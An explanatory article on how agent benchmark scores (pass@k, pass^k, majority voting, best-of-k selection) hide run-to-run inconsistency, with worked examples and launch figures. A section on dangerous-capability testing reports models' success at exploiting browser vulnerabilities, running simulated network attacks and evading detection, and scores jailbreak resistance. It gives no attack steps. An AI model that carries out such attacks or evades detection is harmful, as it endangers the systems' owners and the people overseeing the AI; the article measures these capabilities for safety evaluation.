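# Pass@k, pass^k and 50% time horizons: how success figures hide inconsistency in AI agents

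## How repeated runs of an agent become one score

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a code editor. Researchers and AI companies measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. They usually report the result to the public as one number, such as 60% of tasks solved. But an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on another, even when the request is identical. Three measures, all calculated from records of successes and failures, reflect this inconsistency differently. Under pass@k, a task counts as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, while under pass^k all k must succeed. A 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success.

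### One flight change

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A customer asks the airline's agent to move a flight, but the reservation is in basic economy, and the agent's written policy forbids changes to basic economy flights. The tool that changes reservations does not check this rule, so it will carry out a forbidden change. The agent has to look up the reservation, notice the fare class, refuse the request and suggest cancelling and rebooking instead.

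That request, with its policy and database, is a task. A run is one complete attempt at the task, from the customer's first message to the end of the conversation. A second language model plays the customer from hidden instructions, which Yao and colleagues wrote so that only one final state of the database is correct. When the conversation ends, a program called the checker compares the actual database with the correct one and checks whether the agent told the customer any required facts. It then scores the run 1 or 0. On other benchmarks the checker is a set of software tests, a proof checker or a person. Checkers can miss failures. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could break the policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit consent and still pass.

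### Why the second run goes differently

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1.0, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gives this as the default of most providers. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the output should never vary.

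In practice, a model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from September 2025, describes a test in which a large open model received 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0, asking about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

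The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, which can reverse the ranking of two tokens that are almost tied. Researchers disagree about why the order varies. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor. Thinking Machines Lab counters that repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor gives exactly the same result every time. It argues that the order varies with other people's traffic, because a server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the batch size changes the order of the additions.

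Yuan and colleagues ran small open models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied across these combinations with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Higher-precision arithmetic removed nearly all of this variation.

Thinking Machines Lab's modified software made all 1,000 answers identical, but in a speed test on a smaller model it took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) extends exact repetition to different types of processor. Exact repetition doesn't make an agent more dependable in the sense a customer cares about, because the agent might repeat a mistake, and a customer who phrased the request differently would start a different conversation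 anyway.

In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues set the agent to temperature 0 and the simulated customer to 1.0, so the same customer words the same problem differently in every run. The model playing the customer can also affect the agent's score. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept one agent (GPT-5.5) fixed and tried seven customer models. The agent's average score ranged from 64% to 80%, and its score on the airline tasks from 64% to 92%. There were only 50 airline tasks, each run once, so part of the airline spread is luck, and swapping the model is a bigger change than rerunning the same one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench tasks and found the simulators more uniform and more cooperative than the people.

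The agent's environment can also change between runs. τ-bench's database responds identically to identical commands, but many benchmarks rely on outside software that changes after release. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, lists this drift among the defects that build up in agent benchmarks. Its audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents at a computer's command line, found defects of some kind in 28 of 89 tasks. Time limits are another source of variation, and Terminal-Bench's makers recalibrated time, processor and memory allowances in version 4.0 partly to reduce measurement noise.

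Grading can also give different results for the same submission. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) scores agents on how much they speed up existing programs, which requires timing the result. When its developers judged unchanged submissions a second time, the correctness verdict changed for 3 of 96 in one set and 7 of 77 in another.

Small differences between runs affect everything an agent does afterwards, because the model reads its own earlier output and the results of its tool calls before it writes the next step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give an example from a programming task at temperature 0. The agent had to add a method to a class in Django, a widely used web framework. Two runs matched for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with a plan to "search" for the class and the other with a plan to "check" the source code. The first then searched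 a single file whose location it had assumed, and the second searched a whole directory. The first run found the right file but failed because it inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax, while the second run succeeded.

This vivid case shouldn't carry too much weight. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs nearly always diverge within the first 1% of their length, even when they reach the same result, so most early splits must be harmless.

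### The table behind the score

Suppose a researcher runs an agent several times on every task and records whether each run succeeded in a table, with tasks in rows and runs in columns. Each task has a per-task success rate, p, which is the probability that the agent succeeds on it in one run. The researcher can't observe p directly, so they estimate it as c/n, the number of successes divided by the number of runs. The benchmark score, also known as pass@1, is the average of these rates over all tasks. Running each task only once would give the same score on average.

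The examples from here on use two invented agents that face the same ten tasks. Agent A has p = 0.6 on every task. Agent B has p = 1 on six tasks and p = 0 on the other four. Here is how five runs might turn out.

| Task | A, run 1 | A, run 2 | A, run 3 | A, run 4 | A, run 5 | A, share solved | B, every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 80% | 1 |
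| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40% | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20% | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% | 0 |
| **Score** | 70% | 50% | 60% | 40% | 80% | **60%** | **60%** |

Both agents score 60%, but agent B completes task 3 every time, while agent A completes it only slightly more than half the time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random.

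A single run per task cannot separate agents A and B either. Agent A's third run solved six tasks and missed four, and a researcher with only that column could not tell it from agent B's. Repeated runs expose the difference, but five are still few. Agent A looks perfect on task 5 and nearly hopeless on task 6, although its true success rate on both is 60%. At that rate, an estimate from five runs has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, and reducing the error to 5 points takes roughly 100 runs.

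Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work out how the scatter in the rows carries over to the score. For N tasks with independent runs, the standard deviation of a single-run score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)}$$

The term p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. Agent B's score therefore never changes between runs, while agent A's has a standard deviation of 15.5 points. With 500 tasks instead of ten, still at 60% each, agent A's standard deviation would drop to 2.2 points. Its score would then look steady from run to run, even though the agent would still have a 40% chance of failing each task.

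Real agents fall between A and B. *ContractBench* (2026) ran each of its tasks three times at temperature 0, with a simulated clock to keep timing fixed. Most of the variation came from eight tasks in which agents had to make decisions under expiry times or rate limits. The other 25 tasks gave essentially the same result every time.

### How far a single-run score moves

The largest direct measurement for programming agents comes from Bjarnason and colleagues, in February 2026. They ran each of three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) in two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and return the results. They tested each of the six combinations at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0, which made twelve set-ups. Each set-up attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. In each task, the agent has to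 fix a reported problem in real software, and automated tests determine whether it did.

According to one study, most papers run an agent once per task and publish that score. The study itself collected ten scores for each set-up, and the gap between the highest and lowest ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym scaffold averaged 23.9%, but one run scored 21.4% and another 26.4%. The standard deviation for each set-up was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

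Setting the temperature to 0 did not lower the standard deviation in any of the six combinations, though it did delay the point where runs split. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, the median split moved from the 5th token to the 56th, but the model's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

These numbers give some indication of where the agents fall between A and B. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in the simpler scaffold. If it had that same chance on all 500 tasks, as agent A would, the formula above gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points, but the measured one was 1.1. All twelve set-ups were below their equivalent upper limit, though one was only just below. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the individual comparisons are unreliable, but together they suggest that an agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails many tasks, while its results on others vary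 from run to run.

For anyone reading announcements of new models, the awkward part is the size of the gains. At the median standard deviation, two runs of the very same agent would differ by 2 points or more about one time in three. A new model that beats its predecessor by 2 or 3 points on single runs may simply have had the better day. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs of each agent it takes to detect a real gain with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level:

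| True gain | Runs of each agent (standard deviation 1.5 points) |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 10 points | 1 |

Large gains can therefore be trusted even from one run. The exact figures apply only to these models and this benchmark. The score of an agent that solves 95% of 500 tasks varies less, with a standard deviation of at most about 1 point. Scores tend to vary more on smaller benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, so one task changing between pass and fail moves a single-run score by 1.5 points.

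Someone who tests agents on a single task can't average over many tasks to reduce the noise in the result. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times under fixed settings. The typical spread between runs of the same pairing was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When two pairings were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

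Researchers still run agents only once per task largely because of cost. One pass through τ-bench's 115 retail tasks cost Yao and colleagues around $200 in 2024. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (November 2026) still runs each set-up once per task in its main experiment. It discloses this, acknowledges that chance may decide the result on an individual task, and repeats part of the experiment to check.

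Extra runs also reduce only part of the uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu distinguish between uncertainty from variation across runs of the same task, which shrinks with more runs, and uncertainty about whether the benchmark's tasks represent the wider set that a user cares about. Reducing the latter requires more tasks or better chosen ones. An undated forum analysis, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, looked at Terminal-Bench 2.0, where every agent gets at least five tries at each of 89 tasks. Of 25 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard, 24 were too close to tell apart. The agents were fairly consistent from one try to the next, but 89 tasks were too few to distinguish them.

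## Pass@k: at least one success in k attempts

Pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k runs, comes from program synthesis, the study of software that writes programs. A failed attempt does little harm in that field, and running tests usually shows whether a program works.

### From pseudocode to Codex

In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that translated pseudocode into C++ line by line. Each line had many candidate translations, so the system tried combinations until a program passed a few public tests or the budget of B trials ran out. It then submitted a single program, which also had to pass hidden tests. Kulal and colleagues called the share of accepted programs the "success rate at B". It was 44.7% with 100 trials, against about 25% when the system submitted its first choice.

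*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gave pass@k its present form. It introduced Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, and HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample, 46.8% within ten samples and 72.3% within 100. A problem counted as solved if any of the k programs passed the grading tests, so Codex didn't have to select one program to submit. The SPoC system, by contrast, had to select its program without access to the hidden tests.

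### The estimator, step by step

Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and used all of them to calculate pass@k for every k up to 100. A more obvious way to measure pass@100 is to draw 100 samples and check whether any passes, but that gives only one yes or no per problem, which depends heavily on luck.

Suppose an agent makes n runs at a task and c of them succeed. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick k of those runs, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of these selections contain only failures. The share of selections with at least one success is therefore

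$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If there are fewer than k failures, every selection includes a success and the estimate is 1. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all tasks. In the table of agent A's runs, task 6 had one success in five. Six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain no success, so the estimate of pass@2 for that task is 1 − 6/10, or 40%.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right answer on average if someone repeats the whole experiment many times. Any particular selection of k runs is just k independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging over every possible selection doesn't change that. Chen and colleagues prove the same thing algebraically, using the fact that c follows a binomial distribution:

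$$\text{average share of all-failure selections}=(1-p)^k\times\sum_{j=0}^{m}\binom{m}{j}\,p^{j}\,(1-p)^{m-j},\qquad m=n-k$$

The terms in the sum are the probabilities of each possible number of successes in m runs, so they add up to 1 and only (1 − p)^k remains.

For task 6, estimating p as c/n and putting it into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 1 − 0.8², or 36%, which is too low. This method amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so the same failed run can be drawn twice and counted as two failures. The error can be larger for other tasks. If p = 0.6, the true pass@5 is 99.0%, but the method applied to five runs averages 94.3%.

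The shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, underestimates pass@k on average because (1 − p)^k is convex. When c/n is too low, the estimated chance that all k attempts fail rises by more than it would fall if c/n were too high by the same amount, so the errors don't cancel. Chen and colleagues found that the gap shrinks as samples are added but doesn't fully close even with more than five times as many samples as k. A laboratory that used the shortcut could therefore raise a model's reported score just by sampling more.

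### Counting tests as attempts

The estimator is only valid if n counts separate runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in which n is the number of unit tests for one submission and c is the number of tests it passes. It compares a submission that passes four of ten tests with one that passes two of five. Both programs are broken and pass 40% of their tests. With k = 5, the misused formula gives the first a score of 0.976 and the second 1.000. A program that passed only one of five tests would also score 1.000.

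Tests of one program are not independent, since a single syntax error can make them all fail. A program that passes only one test out of five also doesn't work, whereas one success is enough when a user can pick among five programs.

Jiang and colleagues simulated three agents with eight runs at each of ten tasks. The misused formula gave them pass@5 scores between 0.96 and 0.98, while the correct calculation gave 0.125 for one agent and zero for the other two. The size of that gap depends on their simulation setup. They present the error as current practice in agent benchmarks but demonstrate it only in the code of their own benchmark, CodeBench, so it is unclear how many published scores it affects. The name of their corrected measure, "reliability@k", is misleading because the measure is ordinary pass@k, which needs only one success in k runs.

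They also ran a coding agent once on each of five real tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but resolved only one task. One failed fix passed all 644 tests of existing behaviour but failed both tests of the requested change. Five tasks is a very small sample, but it shows that the share of tests passed can be much higher than the share of tasks completed. In 2021, Chen and colleagues chose not to report the share of tests passed and counted only fully correct programs.

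### Why inconsistency raises the score

Agent A fails a task five times in a row with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so its pass@5 is 99%. Agent B's is still 60%, because it fails the same four tasks on every attempt. The table adds a much weaker agent that succeeds on each task 10% of the time.

| k | Agent A | Agent B | Weak agent (p = 0.1 on every task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 10% |
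| 2 | 84% | 60% | 19% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 60% | 41% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 60% | 65% |
| 25 | over 99.99% | 60% | 93% |

A further attempt helps only on tasks where the outcome can vary. Among agents with the same average, pass@k is highest for one that has the same chance on every task and lowest for one that always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest. Pass@k never falls as k grows, because going from k to k + 1 attempts adds p(1 − p)^k for each task, which is zero or more. From k = 9 onwards, the agent that fails nine times in ten has a higher pass@k than agent B.

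Developers can exploit this by adjusting the temperature. Chen and colleagues found that one of their smaller models had its best pass@1 at temperature 0.2 and its best pass@100 at 0.8. More randomness made the samples more varied, which helps when only one of 100 has to work. A model's pass@1 and pass@100 scores may therefore come from different temperatures, in which case a user won't get both at one setting.

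*Beyond Pass@k* (2025), an earlier paper with the same main title as Jiang and colleagues' paper, shows how pass@k depends on the share of tasks on which a model's success rate is at least some threshold. Pass@k is a weighted average of that share over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and the weights shift towards low thresholds as k grows. At k = 5, half the weight falls on thresholds below 13%, and at k = 100, half falls on thresholds below 0.7%. For very large k, the score is just the percentage of tasks that the model has any chance of solving.

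### Who recognises the successful attempt?

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests choose the best of k samples. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of problems. But when they submitted the sample that the model rated most probable on average, without using the tests to choose, only 44.5% of problems were solved. For 33% of problems, the model had written at least one correct program, but this method selected an incorrect one.

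For code, a user often has some tests, and even weak ones can help a lot in choosing a correct sample. Chen and colleagues tried Codex on problems from coding competitions, where the problem statement includes three worked examples. On the introductory problems, one sample was correct 4.1% of the time, and at least one of 1,000 samples was correct for 25.0% of problems. When they submitted one of the programs that passed the three examples, it was correct 22.8% of the time, so a user with only those examples could achieve most of the pass@1000 score.

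That depends on the tests being good, as *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) points out, and retries make weak tests a bigger problem. If an agent can't do a task, but the tests wrongly accept 2% of its broken programs, the risk of a false success is 2% after one attempt and 87% after 100.

Formal proofs fit the assumption best. A proof checker verifies every step mechanically and rejects any proof with a gap, so a thousand failed attempts waste only computing time. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but only once, however many attempts the agent makes.

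Suppose an agent answers a customer's complaint by email, and three of its four attempts promise a refund the company doesn't owe. Pass@4 counts the task as solved because the fourth is correct. If the agent sends every email, the customer receives three false promises and one correct answer. A benchmark avoids this by resetting the environment before each run, but a company can't reset a customer's inbox. If the agent only drafts the emails, a person can choose the right one, but has to read all four and know the refund policy.

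Irreversible steps also matter inside a single run. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a small model's next actions in identical situations before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. The trained version chose the better action in only 47% of situations in a programming task and 43% in a grid-navigation game. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, those figures rose to 67% and 66%. Much of what the training added was skill at recovering from errors. That skill helps little when an error can't be undone, such as a mistaken bank transfer, so Zhu and colleagues warn about financial and database operations.

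Even where recovery is possible, retries can be undesirable on long tasks that take a lot of time and computation, as Milletarì and Kundu note.

### What retries can reach

Pass@k accurately describes what a user can get when a good checker exists and failures do little harm. For example, a programmer with a thorough test suite can let an agent try ten times overnight and keep whatever passes. Majority voting and best-of-k selection can be used when there is no such checker, but they give a different score.

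Comparing pass@k with pass@1 can also suggest whether a model's failures are concentrated on particular tasks. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out the logic of compiled software without its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the OpenAI model released in September 2026, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol had had the same 55.9% chance on every task, four independent attempts would have brought it to 96%. It gained only 13 points, so most of its failures must have been on tasks it failed repeatedly, as with agent B. Most of Astra's first-attempt failures were on tasks it could solve with more attempts.

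### Room for improvement by training

Researchers who train models use pass@k to estimate how much a model could still improve. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning can only reward a correct solution if the model produces one during training. Even one success in 100 attempts at a task gives the training something to reinforce. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) provides some evidence that pass@k works as a forecast, finding that models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally also had a higher pass@k after it.

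Researchers have also used pass@k, more contentiously, to test whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after such training. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all.

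The invented agents show how training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a model starts with a 30% chance of success on each of ten tasks, and training turns it into agent B. Its pass@1 doubles from 30% to 60%, while its pass@10 falls from 97% to 60%. Someone who delegates a task and accepts the first result should prefer the trained model. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k "not to assess practical utility". *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats the trade-off as general and proves, in a simplified model of training, that once a model's strategies have specialised, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some task.

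In practice, training doesn't always involve that trade-off. Zhu and colleagues found that agents trained on tasks with many steps stayed ahead of their untrained versions as k grew. *AuXSpec* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write formal specifications for programs. At k = 256, the trained model reached 96.3%, compared with 85.7% for its starting version. It solved 33 problems that the starting version didn't, and missed only one that the starting version solved. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 by adding guidance from a teacher model on problems near the limit of what the trained model could solve. As of October 2026, *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) still described the earlier research as divided. The 2025 result seems specific to particular training methods and single-answer problems,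 and probably shouldn't be generalized to agents.

Pass@k can overstate or understate a model's ability. A model can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. Yue and colleagues checked this by hand on the hardest grade-school mathematics problems that their untrained model had solved. For 24 of 25, at least one solution had sound reasoning, so luck explained few of those successes. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless stops at k = 32, on the grounds that larger values reward guessing and blur the differences between models. Failing every attempt also doesn't prove that a task is beyond a model. A model with a 1% success rate would still fail 256 times in a row about 8% of the time. In *AuXSpec*, the starting model's pass@k still rose by 2.7 points when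 k doubled from 128 to 256.

### Searching for dangerous capabilities

Someone trying to break into a computer may need only one success, and will usually know when an attempt has worked. Safety testers therefore have good reason to count a capability as present if a model shows it even once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, uses this approach for ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model gets five attempts at each vulnerability, and full credit if any attempt takes control of the program. Astra scored 100%, though OpenAI cautions that the model may have seen some of these old vulnerabilities in training.

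ExploitBench's scoring is more generous than pass@k in one respect. If no attempt fully succeeds, the score combines the steps completed across all five attempts, so a model can earn credit for a set of steps it never completed in a single run.

When OpenAI tests whether attackers can talk Astra into giving harmful help, it allows them n attempts and counts the model as robust only if it resists every one. The test therefore measures pass@n for the attackers and pass^n for the model.

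Such scores don't measure how easily an attack would work. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the security company Irregular reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 of the company's shorter challenges at least once. Sol's average success rate was 98% on simulated network attacks but only 56% on evading detection. The card also includes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which Sol completed in seven of ten attempts and the older GPT-5.5 in two of ten. Under pass@10, both models count as having solved it. In separate tests of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, published an average alongside its best result. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average with a budget of 10 million tokens, while the best single run in the study completed 22.

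Failed attacks can also alert the defender. For CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, OpenAI reported the average success rate over three runs rather than whether any run succeeded. It did so because it wanted to know how cheaply the model finds weaknesses, and because a model that needs many tries is easier to detect.

A test in which no attack succeeds must be interpreted just as carefully, because an attacker may be able to make far more attempts than the tester. An exploit that works on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.5% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000.

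## Voting, selection and parallel attempts in model launch announcements

Most people who give an agent a task want one result and have no test for picking a good attempt out of ten. A company can still run many attempts for them and select one without using the answer key. The resulting score depends on the selection method as well as the model. It usually falls between pass@1 and pass@k, though a bad selection method can push it below pass@1.

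### Majority vote

In a majority vote, the software puts the same question to the model k times and submits the most common answer. Launch charts label this cons@k (for "consensus") or maj@k. It costs k times as much as a single answer, but the attempts can run in parallel, so the user waits only for the slowest. Companies rarely offer majority voting as a product, but customers can reproduce it by sending a question, for example, 64 times and taking the most common answer.

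Voting needs answers that a program can compare, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. Two agents that fix the same bug rarely write the same patch, so there are usually no matching answers to count.

Take the simplest case, a yes-or-no question with five votes. The vote is right if at least three of the five answers are right:

$$P(\text{vote correct})=\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{5-j}$$

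Majority voting makes a model more accurate on questions it usually gets right and less accurate on questions it usually gets wrong. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly on each of five independent attempts, the majority is correct 68% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority is correct 32% of the time. With 65 votes, these figures become about 95% and 5%.

The effect of voting on a benchmark score depends on how success rates vary across tasks. If all ten tasks were yes-or-no questions, majority voting over five attempts would raise agent A's score from 60% to 68% and leave agent B's at 60%, since B never changes its answer. A third agent with p = 0.9 on five tasks and p = 0.3 on the other five would also average 60%, but voting would lower its score to 58%.

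Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, because wrong answers can scatter. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A correct answer that appears in only 30% of samples can still win if the mistakes are spread out, but one that appears in 40% loses if 45% of samples give the same wrong answer. Given enough votes, the score is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct, so more voting can't fix a mistake that the model makes consistently.

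OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the September 2024 announcement of its first reasoning model, o1, shows both effects. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74.4% with one sample per problem and 83.3% with a vote among 64 samples. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the same vote raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, so most of its wrong answers there must have been ones it gave repeatedly. The earlier, weaker o1-preview rose from 73.3% to 78.3% on the same questions, which put it level with o1 when both used the vote.

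### Best-of-k selection

For essays, patches and proofs written in prose, a second model can score each of the k attempts, and the software submits the highest-scoring one. This takes the compute for k attempts plus the scoring. The same o1 announcement reports a third AIME figure, 93%, achieved by using a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 samples per problem, a setup nobody offered to customers.

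How much selection adds depends on how often the scorer is right when the attempts disagree. With two attempts, call that probability q:

$$P(\text{submitted attempt correct})=p^{2}+2p(1-p)\,q$$

For agent A, a scorer that picks at random (q = 0.5) gives 60%, the same as a single run. A scorer that is right 80% of the time gives 74%, and a perfect one gives 84%, which is pass@2. A scorer that picks the wrong attempt slightly more often than the right one, for example because it favors long and confident explanations, lowers the result below 60%. No scorer can improve agent B's result, because its attempts at a task either all succeed or all fail.

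For coding tasks, an agent's software can also use a project's existing tests, discarding any patch that breaks them before choosing among the rest. Suppose these visible tests catch half of agent A's broken patches and never reject a good one. Out of 100 attempts, 60 good patches and 20 of the 40 bad ones survive, so a random survivor is correct 75% of the time. For an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, the same filter raises the success rate to only 18%.

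OpenAI combined the two methods when it entered a specially trained version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allows 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs, then chose 50 using the public examples, tests it had written itself and a learned scoring function. It earned 213 points, while OpenAI calculated that choosing at random would have earned 156 on average. When OpenAI relaxed the rules to 10,000 submissions per problem, the model reached 362 points, above the gold-medal threshold, without any selection of its own. That last figure is close to a pass@10,000 because the contest's grader identified the successful programs.

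### Anthropic's "high compute" figures

Anthropic used both filters in 2025 for its scores on SWE-bench Verified, the 500 software repairs described earlier. The February announcement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 62.3% as the main result and 70.3% in a lighter bar. According to a footnote, Anthropic got the higher score by sampling "multiple" attempts in parallel, discarding patches that broke the project's visible tests, ranking the rest with a scoring model and submitting the winner. It used no information from the hidden tests that decide the grade. The footnote didn't give the number of attempts, so readers couldn't work out the cost.

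The footnote also shows that part of the 8-point gap came from using fewer tasks. The 70.3% covered only the 489 tasks that ran on Anthropic's computers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63.7% on those tasks without the extra attempts, so the procedure added 6.6 points and leaving out the other 11 tasks added 1.4.

Anthropic didn't offer customers the parallel sampling behind the 70.3% score in the deployed model, according to its research post on the model's extended thinking. A software team could have built something similar around its own tests, but it would have needed its own scoring model. Anthropic continued to publish similar pairs of scores with Claude 4 in May 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. For Sonnet 4.5, the lower score was an average over ten trials, which is about as reliable as a single-run score gets.

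### Several agents, one merged answer

In the newest procedure, several copies of a model work on the question at once, and a final step compares or combines their findings into one answer instead of picking a winner. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 Heavy with this procedure in July 2025. Musk said it was more than a vote, because sometimes only one of the agents spots the trick and can then show it to the others. A merging step can in principle keep a correct minority answer that a vote would discard, but it can also reject a correct majority answer.

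Customers can pay for models that use parallel attempts. xAI offered Heavy through a $300-a-month subscription, ten times the price of its ordinary plan. OpenAI said in August 2025 that GPT-5 pro also used parallel computation, and Google included its Deep Think mode in a plan that cost about $250 a month. But the product can still differ from the system behind the announced result. The Deep Think system that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad took hours over its problems. Google sold subscribers a faster version, which performed at bronze level in Google's own tests.

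OpenAI still sells a separate higher tier, Astra Pro, to users on its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, according to its launch post for GPT-6 Astra. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), a directory entry, notes that the reseller OpenRouter lists an Astra Pro at the same price per token as the standard model. A mode that uses several times as many tokens would still cost several times as much per task.

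The entry also mentions a trial feature in OpenAI's developer interface that lets the model hand parts of its work to subagents. Splitting up a job differs from attempting it repeatedly. If ten subagents each do a necessary part and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 60% of the time unless something catches the errors.

Companies have published a fair number of paired scores for these procedures:

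| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Extra attempts | How the result was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, AIME 2024 | 74.4% | 83.3% | Vote of 64 |
| o1, AIME 2024 | 74.4% | 93% | Scoring function, 1,000 samples |
| o1, GPQA Diamond | 77.3% | 78.0% | Vote of 64 |
| Grok 3, AIME 2025 | 77.3% | 93.3% | Vote of 64 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified (489 tasks) | 63.7% | 70.3% | Visible tests, then scoring model |
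| Claude Opus 4, SWE-bench Verified | 72.5% | 79.4% | Visible tests, then scoring model |
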